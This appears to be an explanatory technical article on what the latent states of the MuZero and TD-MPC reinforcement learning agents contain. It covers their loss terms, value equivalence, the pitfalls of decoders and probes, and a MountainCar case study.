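# Decoding observations from the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC agents

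## How MuZero and TD-MPC learn latent states without reconstructing observations

MuZero and TD-MPC are reinforcement learning algorithms that plan with a model of their environment learned from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero and applied it to three board games and 57 Atari video games. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC for simulated robots, which need continuous motor commands instead of moves from a list. Both algorithms plan inside a latent state, an array of numbers that a neural network computes from what the agent observes. Unlike many earlier agents of this kind, they do not train the latent state so that another network can reconstruct the observation from it.

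It is not obvious what the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC contain. The published algorithms have no decoder, so researchers have tried to find out by adding one, a network that tries to reconstruct the board, the screen or the robot's pose from the latent state. What a decoder could recover depends on what training puts into the latent state, which is determined by a handful of loss terms, the error measures that training reduces.

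### Rewards, policies and values

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions: it gives every action a probability in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

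$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes this number in every state. Often it sees only an observation, not the state itself. For instance, a single Atari frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and uses the predictions to plan. Before MuZero, model-based agents usually predicted the next observation or the true next state. Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation, and that even a compact latent model uses most of its capacity on potentially irrelevant detail if it has to reproduce the pixels.

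### MuZero: three networks and a search

MuZero consists of three networks, which the paper calls the representation, dynamics and prediction functions. The encoder $h$ (the representation function) takes recent observations and returns a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy $p$ and a value $v$:

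$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, z^k = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(z^k)$$

On Atari, the encoder receives the last 32 frames at 96 by 96 pixels and the 32 actions that led to them, about 1.18 million numbers in total. It returns a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in all. In Go, the input is the last eight board positions, and the latent keeps the board's 19 by 19 layout, with 256 numbers per point. MuZero rescales every latent to lie between 0 and 1.

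To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. Each simulation starts at the root, the latent state of the current position, and takes the action with the highest score at every node. An action's score is its average value in the search so far plus a bonus, which is larger for actions that have a high probability under the predicted policy and for actions that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, one call to the dynamics network produces a new latent state and one call to the prediction network evaluates it. MuZero then uses the new value and the rewards along the path to update the average value of every action on that path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then draws its move from a search policy given by the number of visits to each action at the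 root.

In MuZero's search tree, only the root is an encoded latent, computed from a real observation. Every other node is an unrolled latent, which the dynamics network produces from an earlier latent without a new observation. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment. Below the root, the search does not use the rules of the game, and it can continue past the end of a game.

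Training uses stored games. MuZero picks a position, encodes it, and unrolls the dynamics network for $K = 5$ steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \right] + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $u$ is the reward the environment gave, and $\pi$ is the policy the tree search produced for that position. $G$ is the value target, which in board games is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of the return after them. MuZero omits the reward term in board games because there are no rewards before the end. The last term only keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

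Training adjusts all three networks together. The error at each step flows back through the dynamics network to the encoder, so a wrong value prediction five moves ahead changes how the agent encodes the present position. This effect is weak because MuZero halves the gradient each time it passes back through the dynamics network, leaving 1/32 of it after five steps. Only the reward, value and policy terms and the penalty on large weights shape the encoder.

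Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state need not hold enough information to reconstruct the observation or match the true state of the environment, and that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero's loss also has no term that compares the unrolled latent after $k$ steps with the encoded latent of the observation that actually followed. This matters a good deal for decoding, because the two can be quite different arrays as long as they lead to the same rewards, values and policies.

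MuZero still planned well. In Go, its search matched that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, which searches with the real rules. This held even when both had 10 seconds per move, although MuZero had trained on searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains from longer search levelled off at around 100 simulations, possibly, according to the paper, because the model was less accurate there. These results measure playing strength, and a latent state could support strong play without resembling a board.

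### TD-MPC and TD-MPC2: a loss on the latent itself

TD-MPC has an encoder $h$, a dynamics network $d$, a reward network $R$, a value network $Q$ and a policy network $\pi$. The value network scores a latent state together with an action, so $Q(z, a)$ estimates the return from taking $a$ in $z$ and acting well afterwards. Training encodes the first observation of a short stored sequence and unrolls the dynamics network from there, as MuZero does. The loss at each step $i$ is

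$$\mathcal{L}_i = c_1\|R(z_i,a_i) - r_i\|^2 + c_2\|Q(z_i,a_i) - \left(r_i + \gamma Q^-(z_{i+1}, \pi(z_{i+1}))\right)\|^2 + c_3\|d(z_i,a_i) - h^-(s_{i+1})\|^2$$

The reward and value terms are similar to MuZero's. The value target here is one real reward plus the agent's own discounted estimate for the next step. The minus sign marks slow-moving copies of the networks, which keep the targets steady. The last term, the consistency loss, pulls the unrolled latent towards the slow-moving encoder $h^-$'s encoding of the actual next observation.

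Hansen and colleagues added the consistency term as a substitute for predicting observations. They acknowledge that predicting future states or pixels gives a rich training signal, but say it forces the network to model everything in view, even shading. Predicting the next latent state gives a signal at every step without predicting an image. They also write that the agent learns its latent representation "purely from rewards", which seems inconsistent with their loss. Gradients from all three terms flow back through the unrolled steps into the encoder, and the consistency term contains no reward.

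TD-MPC trains its policy network separately to choose actions with high $Q$ values. The policy loss updates only the policy network's weights, whereas in MuZero it also helps determine what the latent contains.

TD-MPC chooses each action by planning over a short horizon. It encodes the observation, samples 512 random action sequences of five steps plus a few from the policy network, and runs each through the dynamics network. The score of a sequence is the sum of its predicted rewards plus $Q$ at the last latent, which estimates the return beyond the horizon. The planner keeps the best 64 sequences, shifts its sampling towards them, and repeats this six times by default. The agent then carries out only the first action and plans again at the next step.

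*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) kept this design and made it more robust, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. TD-MPC2 handled 104 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It plans three steps ahead instead of five. It predicts reward and value by classification over 101 bins, so that the scale of a task's rewards no longer disrupts training. The consistency term is still a squared distance, but its target is now the current encoder's output with gradients blocked, whereas TD-MPC used the output of a slow-moving copy of the encoder. The default loss weights are 20 for consistency and 0.1 each for reward and value. Because the terms have different natural sizes, these weights alone do not establish which term affects the encoder most, although they suggest that it is consistency.

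The original TD-MPC put no limits on the latent, and on some tasks its gradients exploded. TD-MPC2 normalises the latent with a method called SimNorm, which splits the default 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group, making its numbers positive and sum to one. This latent is far larger than many of the observations it encodes. The benchmark's pendulum supplies three numbers per step, and its running cheetah supplies 17. MuZero on Atari, by contrast, must compress its input by a factor of 128. TD-MPC2's latent has room for the cheetah's whole observation, so lack of space would not explain any information missing from it.

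The losses that change the encoder in each algorithm are these:

| Loss term | MuZero | TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | yes, except in board games | yes |
| Value | yes | yes |
| Policy | yes | no |
| Consistency with the next encoded latent | absent | yes |
| Reconstruction of the observation | absent | absent |

### Value equivalence

If a model does not have to resemble the environment, it needs some other standard of correctness. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. It rests on the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and returns a new one:

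$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

Applying the operator to $v$ gives the reward from one step of the policy plus the discounted value that $v$ assigns to the next state. Applying it repeatedly converges to the true value function $v_\pi$ from any starting function. Value-based planning methods consist largely of such updates.

A learned model has predicted rewards and transitions of its own, and so it has its own operator $\tilde T_\pi$. Pick some policies and call their set $\Pi$, then pick some functions and call theirs $\mathcal{V}$. For that choice, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

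$$\tilde T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The definition depends on the chosen sets of policies and functions, so a model can satisfy it for one pair of sets and fail it for a larger pair.

### A corridor with a coloured wall

Take a corridor of four cells in a row, with the goal in cell 4. The wall is red or blue; chance decides which at the start of an episode, and the colour then stays put. The agent sees its cell and the colour, which makes eight possible observations. It can move left or right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal pays a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens. The discount factor is 0.9. The true values under three simple policies are the same for a red wall and a blue one:

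| Cell | Always right | Left or right by coin flip | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.524 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.736 | 0 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can drop the wall's colour if its encoder outputs only the cell number. Its dynamics network adds one for a move to the right and subtracts one for a move to the left, except that a left move from cell 1 leaves it in cell 1 and it never leaves cell 4. It predicts a reward of 1 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4. When the model starts in cell 1 with a blue wall and is unrolled for three moves to the right, the latents are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the values are 0.81, 0.90, 1 and 0, exactly as in the real corridor. If the agent's policy is to go right, the reward, value and policy errors in MuZero's loss are all zero. A decoder attached to this latent could recover the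 cell but not the wall's colour.

The same holds for every policy that ignores the colour, since the model then produces the same rewards with the same probabilities as the corridor does. It does not hold for a policy such as "go right if the wall is red, left if it is blue". Under that policy, cell 3 is worth 1 with a red wall and 0 with a blue one, but the value predicted from a latent without the colour must be the same for both. An agent that acts on this latent cannot follow such a policy, so its own experience would not reveal the error, though data from another agent might.

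The corridor also shows why the set of equivalent models shrinks as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. The definition compares models over the same states, so suppose the colour-blind model keeps all eight states but repaints the wall at random after every step. For the policy "always right" and its value function, the true update from cell 1 is $0.9 \times 0.90 = 0.81$. The model's update is the same, so the model is equivalent. It stops being equivalent if $\mathcal{V}$ also includes a function unrelated to the goal that is 1 if the wall is red and 0 if it is blue. From cell 1 with a red wall, the true update is then $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because the wall stays red, while the model's update is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

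In general every pair of a policy and a function yields one equation per state that the model's transition probabilities must satisfy. More pairs mean more equations, and extra equations can only remove solutions. Grimm and colleagues give a bound on how much freedom remains. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the set of equivalent transition models has dimension at most

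$$|S|\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

The corridor has eight states and two actions, so an unconstrained transition model has 112 free numbers. With the two policies "always left" and "always right", the bound on free numbers is 96 for two functions and falls by 16 with each further function. At eight functions it reaches zero, and the only model left is the true corridor, including its paint. With "always right" alone, eight functions still leave up to 64 free numbers, because that policy never moves left.

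### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

A function that reports the colour of the wall is a strange thing to demand of a planner. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed such demands by letting the operator run to its limit. They first require agreement after $k$ applications of the Bellman operator instead of one. As $k$ grows without bound, the starting function stops mattering, because every start converges to the policy's value function. What remains is a condition on policies alone:

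$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model that meets this condition is called proper value equivalent. Adding policies still shrinks the set of such models, but the set generally no longer shrinks to a single model, even when all policies are included. A model that meets the condition for every deterministic policy is also sufficient for planning, because its optimal policies are optimal in the environment. The paper also covers cases like the corridor, where the state splits into two parts and the values of all policies in $\Pi$ depend only on the first. A model can then have any dynamics for the second part and remain proper value equivalent.

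The freedom extends to parts of the state that do matter. In a small gridworld of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues plotted the path that the environment's optimal policy takes in one of their proper value-equivalent models. The path had many diagonal moves, which the real gridworld does not allow. The errors cancel out, so every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment.

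The 2021 paper also relates proper value equivalence to MuZero's loss. Under a smoothness assumption on the value error, the expected MuZero loss, multiplied by a constant, is at least as large as the squared proper-value-equivalence error for the agent's current policy. Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on that error. The derivation leaves out many details, as the paper acknowledges. It replaces MuZero's categorical losses with squared errors, treats the search's value estimate as equal to the network's, and has no policy term. It also covers only one policy at a time, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. Adding a loss on stored past policies improved MuZero's median Atari score by a small but significant margin, which suggests that training on only the current policy somewhat limits performance in practice.

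*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) places the value losses of MuZero and TD-MPC in one family and proves that, in their usual sampled form, they can have the wrong minimum. The abstract states this broadly, but the results limit the problem to models with random transitions. The original MuZero and TD-MPC both use deterministic dynamics networks, for which the losses are sound even if the environment is random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a limit that does apply to both. Equivalence holds for the policies and values seen in training, and value targets alone do not keep the model accurate once the policy drifts away from those seen in training.

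### What the consistency loss adds

TD-MPC requires agreement between its encoder and dynamics network as well as value equivalence. In the corridor, suppose an encoder maps cell 2 to the number 2 when the agent stands there, while the dynamics network outputs 20 when the agent reaches that cell in imagination from cell 1. If the prediction network returns 0.90 for both, MuZero's loss is still zero (leaving aside the rescaling of latents), but TD-MPC's consistency loss would be $(20-2)^2 = 324$. This loss, which MuZero lacks, trains encoded and unrolled latents to match, so a decoder trained on encoded latents has a fair chance of working on unrolled ones.

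The consistency loss also applies to details that never affect reward, if the encoder includes them in the latent. Suppose the encoder stores the colour as 0 or 1, and the dynamics network loses it and outputs 0.5. The value error stays at zero, but the consistency error is 0.25 at every step. Because gradients do not pass through the target, this loss trains the encoder only to produce a present latent from which the next encoded latent is easy to predict. An untrained encoder is a random network, so its latent will probably contain some of the colour, and the best predictor of the colour at the next step is then the colour now. A stable, predictable detail may well therefore survive in a TD-MPC latent although no reward depends on it. The loss does not require this, however. If the encoder outputs only the cell number, its next output can be predicted perfectly, and all three of TD-MPC's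 loss terms are zero.

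## What a decoder or probe can show about a latent state

Researchers can't tell from the loss terms alone whether a trained agent's latent state contains a detail such as the wall's colour. They can look for it with a decoder, which reconstructs the whole observation, or with a probe, a smaller and often linear model that predicts a single variable, such as that colour or the angle of a joint. Both are trained on examples with known answers, so their outputs depend on those examples and on how complex a function they can fit, as well as on the latent state.

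### Three ways to train a decoder

A post-hoc decoder learns from an agent whose training is over. The researchers freeze the agent's weights, compute latents for a set of observations, and train the decoder on the resulting pairs. *DINO-WM* (2024), which presents a world model (a learned simulator of an environment) for planning from images, uses the squared distance between the decoder's output $q(z_t)$ and the observation:

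$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \|q(z_t) - o_t\|^2, \qquad z_t = h(o_t)$$

Nothing the decoder learns can reach the model, so the latent stays exactly as it was.

A stop-gradient decoder trains alongside the agent without affecting it. The agent in *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) learns its latents by predicting rewards and values, as MuZero does. It also predicts whether the episode continues and which action it has just taken, and it has a term similar to TD-MPC's consistency loss. Its optional decoder receives $\mathrm{sg}(s_t)$ in place of the latent $s_t$. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves the values unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so the reconstruction error changes only the decoder's weights. Because the latents keep changing while the decoder learns, its images may be a little worse than those of a post-hoc decoder.

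A jointly trained decoder does change the agent. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added two terms to MuZero's loss $L_\mu$:

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

Here $L_d$ is the reconstruction error, $L_c$ is a consistency loss, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The gradient of $L_d$ flows through the latent into the encoder and the dynamics network, so the agent learns latents from which the decoder can reconstruct the observation. A good reconstruction shows that a latent can contain enough information to recover the observation and still support planning, but not that training on reward, value and policy alone would have led the agent to encode that information.

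Only post-hoc and stop-gradient decoders describe the latent as the agent made it, because a decoder's gradient can change the agent considerably. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) tested the gradient's effect on an agent of the Dreamer family, which learns its latents by reconstructing images. The agent had an extra decoder that predicted which pixels matter for the task. Letting this decoder's gradient into the world model lowered the final score from 730 to 439 on a cart-and-pole task and from 619 to 376 on a cheetah-running task. The latent may change even when the score does not. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more faithful to the environment.

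### Why decoders draw grey stones

If several observations share a latent, a decoder must give the same output for all of them. Take one pixel or one point on a board. Let $o$ be its true value and $c$ the decoder's output for the latent $z$. Adding and subtracting the mean of $o$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(o-c)^2 \mid z\right] = \mathrm{Var}(o \mid z) + \left(\mathbb{E}[o \mid z] - c\right)^2$$

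The cross term vanishes because deviations from the mean have an average of zero. The variance does not depend on $c$, so the error is smallest when $c = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]$. A decoder that minimises squared error therefore returns the average of the observations that share the latent.

Suppose a stone is at point A in 70% of the boards that share a latent, and at point B in the other 30%. If an occupied point counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, the output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B, which looks like two grey stones. The expected error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ at each point, for a total of 0.42. A decoder that always drew a solid stone at A would be right on 70% of the boards and wrong at both points on the rest, for an expected error of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. Training therefore favours the two grey stones, even though every real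 board has one solid stone.

The decoder averages each point separately, so its picture does not show how the points vary together. If stones appeared at A and B independently, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the picture would be the same, but 21% of the boards would have both stones and another 21% would have neither. The sharpness of the picture also depends on the loss. Absolute error favours the median instead of the mean, and the median is 1 at A and 0 at B, so the same latent would give a crisp board that is wrong 30% of the time.

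The same averaging happens in the corridor if the latent holds only the cell number. In RGB values, red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). If each colour appears in half of the decoder's training episodes, the decoder outputs (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is purple, for every wall. If 90% of those episodes had a red wall, the output would be (0.9, 0, 0.1), which is close enough to red to look right nine times out of ten, although the latent still contains nothing about the colour. For the same reason, anything that never changes, such as the border of a game screen, is decoded perfectly even from an empty latent. The useful evidence comes from the parts of an observation that vary, especially in unusual cases.

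Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) produced this averaging under controlled conditions in *Sensorimotor World Models*. They trained encoders on images of a triangle that moves and turns, requiring each latent to help predict the next one and each pair of successive latents to reveal the action between them. They then froze the encoders and trained decoders on the latents. When the actions controlled both position and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. When the actions controlled only position and the triangle turned at random, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place, the average over all orientations. With no actions, the encoder gave every image nearly the same latent, and the decoder drew a smear of all the positions the triangle had occupied.

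MuDreamer's reconstructions are similar. Burchi and Timofte placed videos of cars behind simulated robots, and the stop-gradient decoder reconstructed the robot's body correctly against a blurred or single-coloured background. One would expect this if the latent had largely dropped the video.

### Measuring a readout with R²

For a probe that predicts a number, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the prediction accounts for:

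$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ are the true values, $\hat{y}_i$ are the probe's predictions, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the mean. On new data the score can be negative, because a probe can do worse than the mean. For the grey stone at A, the squared error and the variance among the boards that share the latent are both $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so $R^2$ among those boards is 0. Some papers report the squared error divided by the variance, which is $1 - R^2$, as *H-JEPA* (2026) does for its probes of a world model for visual planning.

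A probe's $R^2$ depends on how much the variable varies in the test data. Suppose a probe reads a pole's angle with a typical error of 0.1 radians. If the angle has a standard deviation of 1 radian, $R^2$ is $1 - 0.01/1 = 0.99$. If a skilled agent keeps the pole nearly upright and the standard deviation is only 0.1 radians, the same error gives an $R^2$ of 0. Scores from a skilled agent and an unskilled one are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same test states.

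### Information that a decoder misses

A poor reconstruction may be due to the decoder rather than the latent state. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows reconstructions of one held-out image as a decoder is trained on frozen latents. They become steadily more accurate although the latent never changes, so the blur in the early reconstructions came from the decoder.

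Researchers can check whether errors in a decoded picture come from the decoder by measuring how well it works on ordinary encoded latents. *LePlanner* (2026), which trains a controller to plan inside a world model, does this for two environments. In a two-room navigation task, the decoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 54.8 decibels on held-out episodes, or a typical error of about 0.2% of the brightness range. The paper therefore treats errors in those pictures as errors of the world model. In a task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block, the decoder was only 3.7 times better than predicting the average image. Its pictures showed where the block was, but the paper does not treat their blur as evidence about the world model.

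A decoder's images are a poor guide to whether the latent state encodes small objects, because these objects contribute little to squared error. A ball of four pixels covers 0.04% of a 96 by 96 image, so leaving it out barely increases the error. Guei and colleagues' decoder fails to draw the ball in Breakout, but this is weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. A probe for the ball's coordinates is a better test because its loss depends entirely on predicting them.

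When the encoder is trained jointly with the decoder, small objects can be missing from the latent itself, not only from the decoded picture. Burchi and Timofte observe that DreamerV3, whose encoder learns from the reconstruction error, can lose small but crucial objects while it models irrelevant background. On a task of catching a ball in a cup, with videos in the background, DreamerV3 scored 27.9, slightly below the 31.5 of random actions, and MuDreamer scored 904.5.

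Linear probes can also miss information that a nonlinear probe would find. Suppose a latent stores a position $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probe must predict the distance from the centre, $|x|$. The latent completely determines $|x|$, but the best linear prediction is a constant, because $|x|$ falls as often as it rises when $x$ increases. The linear probe therefore scores 0, while a small neural network could score close to 1. The value and reward networks in MuZero and TD-MPC are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

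A failed probe means more when other probes succeed on the same latent. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) looked for a hidden coefficient that governs how an observation changes over time. Probes on the model's latents scored no better than probes with shuffled targets, within about 0.02 of zero. The coefficient could be recovered from the input, since products of successive frames gave an $R^2$ of 0.81. Probes for a known linear function of the same latents scored between 0.85 and 1.0, so the method worked. Vakalis concludes that this particular readout failed, but does not claim that the latents contain no information. That caution seems justified, because in another experiment in the paper an input stream slightly improved the model's predictions even though a linear probe could not recover the relevant parameter from it.

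### Information that training did not put there

A good readout can be equally misleading. Take the pendulum, whose observation is three numbers, and suppose an untrained encoder multiplies them by a random matrix $W$ to make a latent of 512 numbers, $z = Wo$. The three columns of $W$ are almost certainly independent, so a linear probe can recover the observation exactly:

$$o = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top z$$

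The probe's $R^2$ is 1, though the encoder has learned nothing. A real encoder is nonlinear, so the recovery would be approximate, but a wide one can still preserve most of the information in a small input. High probe scores on a TD-MPC2 latent should therefore be compared with scores from the same network before training. A higher score after training means that training has made the variable easier to decode, while a lower score means that training has probably discarded some information about it.

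The probe may also have learned the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in a language model called ELMo. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal states. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

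| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, as did a suitable penalty on large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular safeguard, did not help consistently.

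Later work has criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Selectivity is therefore best used as a warning sign. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the representation, which penalises probes that need a lot of complexity or data.

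The corridor has the same weakness, even though agents have no vocabulary, because all eight of its observations will appear in both the training and the test data. If the latent separates them, a flexible probe can learn any labelling of the eight, even a random one, and still score perfectly on new episodes. The problem is subtler in larger environments. In Go, the number of stones grows with the move number, so a probe that recovers only the move number will do better than predicting the mean. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where success depended on the position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat that control. The equivalent for Go is to shuffle boards from the same move number.

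Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Holding out whole episodes avoids this. A nearest-neighbour lookup, which returns the answer from the stored example closest to the test case, then shows how much memorization alone can achieve. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a lookup and an untrained network as baselines for a TD-MPC2 agent that swings up a pendulum.

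With hundreds of latent numbers, even a linear probe can overfit. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty on large weights to the squared error:

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, found that probes without the penalty gave strongly negative $R^2$ for some variables on a TD-MPC2 latent of 768 numbers. Choosing $\lambda$ on a held-out part of the training data fixed this. Without that fix, the negative scores might have been mistaken for evidence that the latent lacked those variables.

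### Encoded and unrolled latents

A decoder $D$ can read the encoded latent of an observation, or the unrolled latent that the dynamics network predicts for the same moment from $k$ steps earlier:

$$D\big(h(o_{t+k})\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D\big(\hat z_{t+k}\big), \quad \hat z_{t+k} = g(\dots g(h(o_t), a_t)\dots, a_{t+k-1})$$

Decoding an encoded latent tests what the encoder retains, while decoding an unrolled latent tests what the model predicts, since the agent has not seen the target observation. The agent plans mostly on unrolled latents, so good reconstructions from encoded latents are weak evidence that its plans are accurate.

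*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of hierarchical planning with a world model, trains its decoder on encoded latents first and then sets reconstructions from encoded and predicted latents side by side. If the first kind is clear and the second is wrong, the loss happened somewhere after encoding. For single variables, Vakalis measures the gap with a probe $\phi$ and divides it by the variable's spread $\sigma_\phi$:

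$$e_\phi = \frac{|\phi(\hat z_{t+k}) - \phi(z_{t+k})|}{\sigma_\phi}$$

Here $z_{t+k}$ is the encoded latent and $\sigma_\phi$ is the standard deviation of its readout, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by one standard deviation. The gap can be small even when neither readout matches the environment. In the corridor, for example, a decoder can wrongly render the wall purple from both latents. Vakalis therefore reports the probe's $R^2$ alongside the gap.

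A large gap can appear even when the dynamics network has kept the information. If the encoder represents cell 2 by 2 and the dynamics network represents it by 20, as in the earlier example, a decoder trained only on encoded latents would read 20 as a cell that does not exist. A decoder trained on unrolled latents could learn that 20 means cell 2. This problem is more likely in MuZero, which has no consistency loss. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewards, values and policies give the dynamics network too little to learn from when data are scarce. The paper's MuZero variant, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss whose target has at least a few hundred numbers.

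Guei and colleagues train their decoder on both encoded latents and latents unrolled for up to five steps. Beyond five steps, the decoder's inputs also differ from those it was trained on, so a bad image could be partly due to the decoder. Randomness in the environment also causes blur. If an object moves at random, no model can predict its position from earlier frames, and even the best decoder will blur it across the places it might have reached.

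### Decodable and used

A probe can also recover a variable that the agent does not use. Suppose the corridor's encoder returns two numbers, the cell and the colour, and the value network takes only the cell as input. A probe for the colour has an $R^2$ of 1, but the colour has no effect on any value the agent computes.

To tell whether the agent uses a variable, one must change it in the latent and observe the effect. Changing the colour from 0 to 1 does not change the predicted value, but changing the cell from 1 to 2 raises the value of always moving right from 0.81 to 0.90, as the same move would in the real corridor. A stricter test unrolls the edited latent and compares the result with a simulator started from the edited state, as Francisco and colleagues do for the pendulum.

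Interventions can also show where a variable in the latent came from. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis trained a model that could learn a physical parameter from single frames or from motion over time. Either source was enough when the model trained with it alone. When both were available, swapping one input stream at a time between episodes showed that the parameter in the latent came from the frames. This held even in a setting where removing the motion information would have raised the training loss more than removing the frame information.

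Editing a latent can also mislead. Changing one variable may disturb others or produce an array that no observation would give, which makes the agent's response hard to interpret. The agent may also fail to respond to an edit even when it depends on the edited variable. If the encoder stores the cell number twice and the value network uses only the second copy, editing the first copy changes nothing, although the agent depends on the cell for every decision.

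## MountainCar: a two-variable world inside a four-number latent

One of the earliest attempts to look inside MuZero's latent space used MountainCar, a two-variable task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on this task and plotted their latent states. For the standard agent, they drew the latents as points in space and marked each point with the car's known state or its predicted value, without using a decoder or a probe. Guei and colleagues later made similar plots for Go, Gomoku and three Atari games.

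### The car and the agent

Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation of the standard version, gives the full rules. The agent observes the car's position $x$, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity $\dot x$, between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step it pushes left ($a=0$), coasts ($a=1$) or pushes right ($a=2$), and the car moves according to

$$\dot x_{t+1} = \dot x_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \dot x_{t+1}$$

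The cosine term represents gravity in a valley whose floor lies near $x = -0.52$. Halfway up the right slope, at $x = 0$, gravity takes 0.0025 off the velocity at each step and the engine adds only 0.001, so the car cannot drive straight up from the floor. It has to back up the left slope first and gain speed on the way down.

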